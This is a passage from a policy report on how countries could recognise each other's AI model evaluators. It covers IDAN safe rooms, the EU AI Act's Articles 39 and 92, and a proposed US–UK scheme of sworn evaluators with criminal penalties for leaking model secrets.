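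### Safe rooms in partner countries

Some data owners allow access from abroad. *Building human networks to drive forward innovations in international data access* (Wiltshire, Lichtwardt and Bishop, 2024) traces the practice to 2004, when a German employment research institute, the IAB, opened an access point at a data archive in the United States. In 2018 six European centres founded the International Data Access Network (IDAN), in which each partner provides supervised rooms where researchers can view the others' data.

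A researcher in a room at the University of Essex can now read French or German files that never leave their home servers. CASD, the French partner, says the centres compared one another's security requirements and sanctions before agreeing to open the rooms. Each centre still decides who may see its own data, but accepts its partner's room and supervision.

British data owners disagree about whether this is safe enough. Wiltshire and colleagues list ONS among IDAN's founders, yet ONS bars all foreign access to its own service. The UK Data Service's *Apply to access non-ONS data from outside UK* describes access to other controlled British data from safe rooms abroad. Growth has also been slow, which Wiltshire and colleagues blame on limited funding, legal barriers and national statistical offices' lack of incentive to pay for such connections.

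Safe rooms protect statistical data better than they protect frontier models. A researcher who memorises a few rows of anonymous data learns very little, but a tester who remembers one working jailbreak can use it after leaving. AI institutes could use safe rooms too, but they would still need credible penalties for testers who misuse what they remember.

### Article 39 and foreign experts in the EU

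Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, assessment bodies established in another country can do the work of the EU's "notified bodies", the organisations that check certain products before sale, if the EU has an agreement with that country. The foreign bodies must meet the requirements for notified bodies in Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements include procedures to keep clients' information confidential and, usually, liability insurance.

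No agreement of this kind for AI appears to be public. Britain would be an obvious candidate, but its 2020 trade agreement with the EU left out mutual recognition of such assessments. British firms can instead work through a company in the EU. BSI already certifies medical devices for the EU through a Dutch company, and in March 2026 it obtained temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditor to assess biometric AI systems under the Act. Secrecy is also easier to enforce against a local company, because it has staff and money in an EU country, where a client can sue and police can search. An assessor recognised under Article 39 could keep its staff and money in its own country.

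Even with an agreement in force, Article 39 would not let AISI or CAISI test a frontier model on the EU's behalf. Notified bodies assess "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in biometrics or medical devices, and for most other high-risk uses the developer assesses its own system. General-purpose models fall under a separate chapter, which makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for evaluating them.

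Individual foreigners have a better chance of evaluating models for the EU. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, including members of a scientific panel set up under Article 68. The Act requires expertise and independence from AI developers but not EU citizenship. The Commission's rules for the panel reserve most places for citizens of the EU and closely associated countries but leave some for others, so a British academic could examine an American model for the EU.

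Panel members must keep what they learn confidential and publish a declaration of interests, and they may not take instructions from anyone. The ban on instructions would make it awkward for a serving AISI official to join while still reporting to a manager in London.

If the British academic leaked material from London, the Commission could only end the appointment and sue for damages. Britain's Official Secrets Act would help only if the academic also worked for the British government and had received the material in that role. The EU is thus less strict than the Census Bureau about where its experts live, but its penalties for leaking are much weaker.

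### Proposals for recognition between states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole countries. It would check whether each country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards on AI developers, while those regulators continued to deal with the developers directly. Members would ban imports of AI-reliant goods from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting key inputs such as specialised chips to them. The proposal drew on bodies that audit countries' rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering.

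Applied to evaluators, the proposal would put pressure on a government that failed to punish its own leakers, without requiring extradition. But the sanction is out of proportion to the problem. The United States would not stop importing British software because one tester in London had sold a safeguard design. The proposal also depends on an agreed standard for regulating AI, which did not exist in 2023 and still does not. CAISI is tasked with guarding American technology against other governments' regulation, which suggests that Washington would not submit to certification by an international body.

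More recent proposals focus on the audit rather than the country. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Trager wrote with staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and many other organisations, proposes levels of assurance. These range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Charnock and colleagues do something similar for access, describing how much of the model an evaluator can examine, how much information the developer provides and how long the work lasts.

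Scales like these would help a government understand a foreign audit. If an American auditor had only a week with the public version of a model, a British official could see at once that the result was worth less than it sounded. But the scales don't establish who decides whether an auditor is fit to do the work. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would carry out the audits, so governments would want somebody else to decide.

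Recognition could also be narrower, confirming only that a particular person has passed agreed checks and would face prosecution at home for leaking. The table compares the options against the four conditions that recognition systems in other fields share.

| Proposal | What another state would accept | Is there a stable standard? | Do members check each other? | Can a state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
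| Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | That a country regulates its AI developers properly | No | Yes, through an international body | Hardly, because members must restrict trade with uncertified countries |
| Graded audits (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | An audit of a stated depth | Partly: a scale, but few agreed tests | Not yet settled | Yes |
| Article 39, if the EU extended it to frontier models | A foreign body's assessment | No | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
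| Sworn status for individuals | That a person is vetted and punishable | Mostly: vetting and secrecy rules already exist | Could copy IDAN's comparison of rules | Yes |

### Objections to recognition

Test methods are the first obstacle. AISI and its partners have agreed best practice only for automated tests, and AISI says that guidance on testing agents is still to come. The British roadmap warns that certifying methods too early could suggest a consensus that does not exist and make firms slower to improve them. Singapore deals with this by making accreditation expire after a year, which keeps the requirements current but does not make two laboratories' results comparable. It is easier to leave methods out, because checking testers' criminal records and prosecuting those who sell secrets do not require an agreed benchmark for cyberattacks.

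Penalties also differ, from none under the AI Act for the EU's outside experts to five years in prison for a researcher sworn in by the Census Bureau. A developer might reasonably prefer to show its model only to evaluators who face the heaviest penalties.

Countries probably do not need identical sentences for leaks. IDAN's partners compared their sanctions and went ahead without a common criminal code. It would be enough for each country to make the offence punishable by at least a year's imprisonment, which would meet the threshold in the US–UK extradition treaty. The likelihood of prosecution matters more than the maximum sentence. Prosecutors rarely use the Trade Secrets Act or the Official Secrets Act, and a British prosecutor may see little public interest in a case whose only victim is a company in California. A recognition agreement could oblige the home state to refer every deliberate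 leak to its prosecutors and to explain any decision not to charge.

Security rivalry is a harder problem. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI, though it did not allege that AISI had leaked anything. An agreed status for AISI's testers would not have prevented this request. The American government would only sign an agreement that lets it refuse access, and it could use that power to shut a partner out for commercial or political reasons. Requiring written reasons for each refusal would make a blanket exclusion more embarrassing but would not prevent one.

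The objection is decisive between hostile states, because home prosecution depends on the home state wanting to prosecute. If a government orders its own evaluators to hand over a foreign developer's secrets, their oath to that government does not protect the developer. Recognition of this kind could therefore work between Britain and the United States, or among most of the Network's members, but it could not bring Chinese evaluators into tests of American models.

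The remaining worry is that evaluators could seek accreditation wherever the checks are least strict, much as vendors can pick a lenient Common Criteria laboratory.

A race to the bottom is less likely with a secrecy status, for two reasons. Only the state where an evaluator lives and works needs the power to grant the status, so an evaluator would have to emigrate to seek it from a more lenient state. Developers also have good reason to want a strict judge of whether a tester can keep a secret, even if they might like a lenient judge of their model's safety. That is a good argument for keeping the two judgements separate, since combining them would let a developer reject an inconvenient tester on the pretext of security.

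### A US–UK scheme for sworn evaluators

Britain and the United States could start with a scheme that recognises only a person's status. Each country would still run its own tests and draw its own conclusions. Classified material would stay under the existing security agreement.

Each side would need a new law. Congress could give CAISI a power like the Census Bureau's to swear in staff, contractors and visitors, with the same five-year maximum prison sentence for unlawful disclosure. Parliament could create an equivalent status and give AISI the power to grant it. Both countries' offences would have to cover secrets belonging to the partner institute and the developers, as well as the government's own. They would also have to apply to anyone who has taken the oath, wherever they are and even after they change jobs.

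An evaluator would go through these steps:

1. The home institute checks the evaluator's identity, record and outside interests, and gives training in handling secret material.
2. The evaluator swears to keep it secret for life, and the institute adds the name to a list that it shares with its partner.
3. The partner accepts the status without repeating the checks, or refuses that person within ten working days and gives its reasons in writing.
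4. The evaluator opens the partner's material only in rooms that both institutes have approved, in either country.
5. After five years the evaluator applies again, as accredited researchers in Britain do.

The rooms would work like IDAN's. An AISI tester could use a model on an American server from a supervised room in London, or from CAISI's offices while visiting. Accreditation would not replace an export licence, but the Commerce Department, which runs both CAISI and export licensing, could write licences that covered anyone on the list. Developers would then not have to check each tester's citizenship.

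The number of evaluators should be manageable, since AISI has little more than a hundred technical staff and the UK Statistics Authority already keeps track of more than 6,400 researchers. Accreditation might take too long, however. The Census Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months, while AISI may have only weeks with a new model, so the institutes would have to swear people in long before a particular test. Until they are sworn in, new recruits could work on public models or under a sworn colleague's supervision, which the British research scheme allows for people still gaining experience.

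A residence rule as strict as the Census Bureau's would hurt AISI, which recruits from all over the world. Requiring two years' residence in Britain would be a reasonable compromise, because it would give investigators some local records to check. AISI could still employ people who had lived there for less time, but they would not see CAISI's secrets.

If a British consultant in London sold an American developer's safeguard design today, the developer would have to hope that the buyer had paid from New York, that an English court would see the sale as fraud, and that a British extradition judge would accept that the same conduct, with the countries reversed, would be a crime in Britain. Under this scheme, the consultant would have taken the oath before seeing the design. British police could arrest the consultant, and British prosecutors would need to prove only that the consultant knowingly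 or recklessly disclosed protected material. The developer would supply evidence, and extradition would be unnecessary.

British institutes would gain as well. If every American who opened AISI's private cyber challenges had sworn an oath covering that material, AISI could lend the challenges more safely, and the two institutes could find out why their scores differ.

The scheme would work less well for someone who leaves both countries. Suppose an Indian researcher at AISI takes the oath, resigns, goes home and publishes an unreleased model's weaknesses. The researcher would have committed a British offence, an improvement on the present law, but Britain would need India's help to make an arrest. Screen-only access would at least leave the researcher with no files to publish. If an institute still considered the risk too high, it could restrict its most dangerous material to people with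 lasting ties to one of the two countries, though that would exclude some of its best testers.

Private evaluators could join if an institute swore in their staff individually. This would reach people whom the Official Secrets Act does not cover, such as an English company's researcher working only for an American developer. Some would refuse to accept a risk of prison that their present contracts do not carry. Evaluators would also want firm protection for reporting wrongdoing. The Digital Economy Act is a useful model because it exempts whistleblowing disclosures that employment law protects, and publication for journalism in the public interest. American developers would probably fight the journalism exemption. The whistleblowing exemption would need a list of officials in both countries who could receive reports, since a disclosure that is lawful in London may not currently be protected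 in Washington.

The British proposals would let the UK Statistics Authority suspend a researcher who has "brought the accreditation scheme into disrepute". In AI testing, a developer could try to use such wording against an evaluator who had published an unwelcome but lawful finding. Accreditation should therefore be withdrawn only for dishonesty, careless handling or actual breaches, with a right of appeal to someone outside the institute.

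Before the scheme began, each institute would need to see a sample of the other's vetting files and visit its rooms. With only two members, repeating this every year at first would take little work. If one side found the other's checks too weak, it could stop accepting new evaluators while existing tests continued. In an emergency, it could suspend all evaluators for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days.

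Under such a narrow agreement, both institutes would still repeat each other's tests. They could later try recognising each other's results, beginning with large sets of fixed questions that both had run on the same open model. Recognising the results of expert attacks on safeguards would have to wait much longer, because two skilled testers may find different weaknesses in the same model without either having made a mistake.
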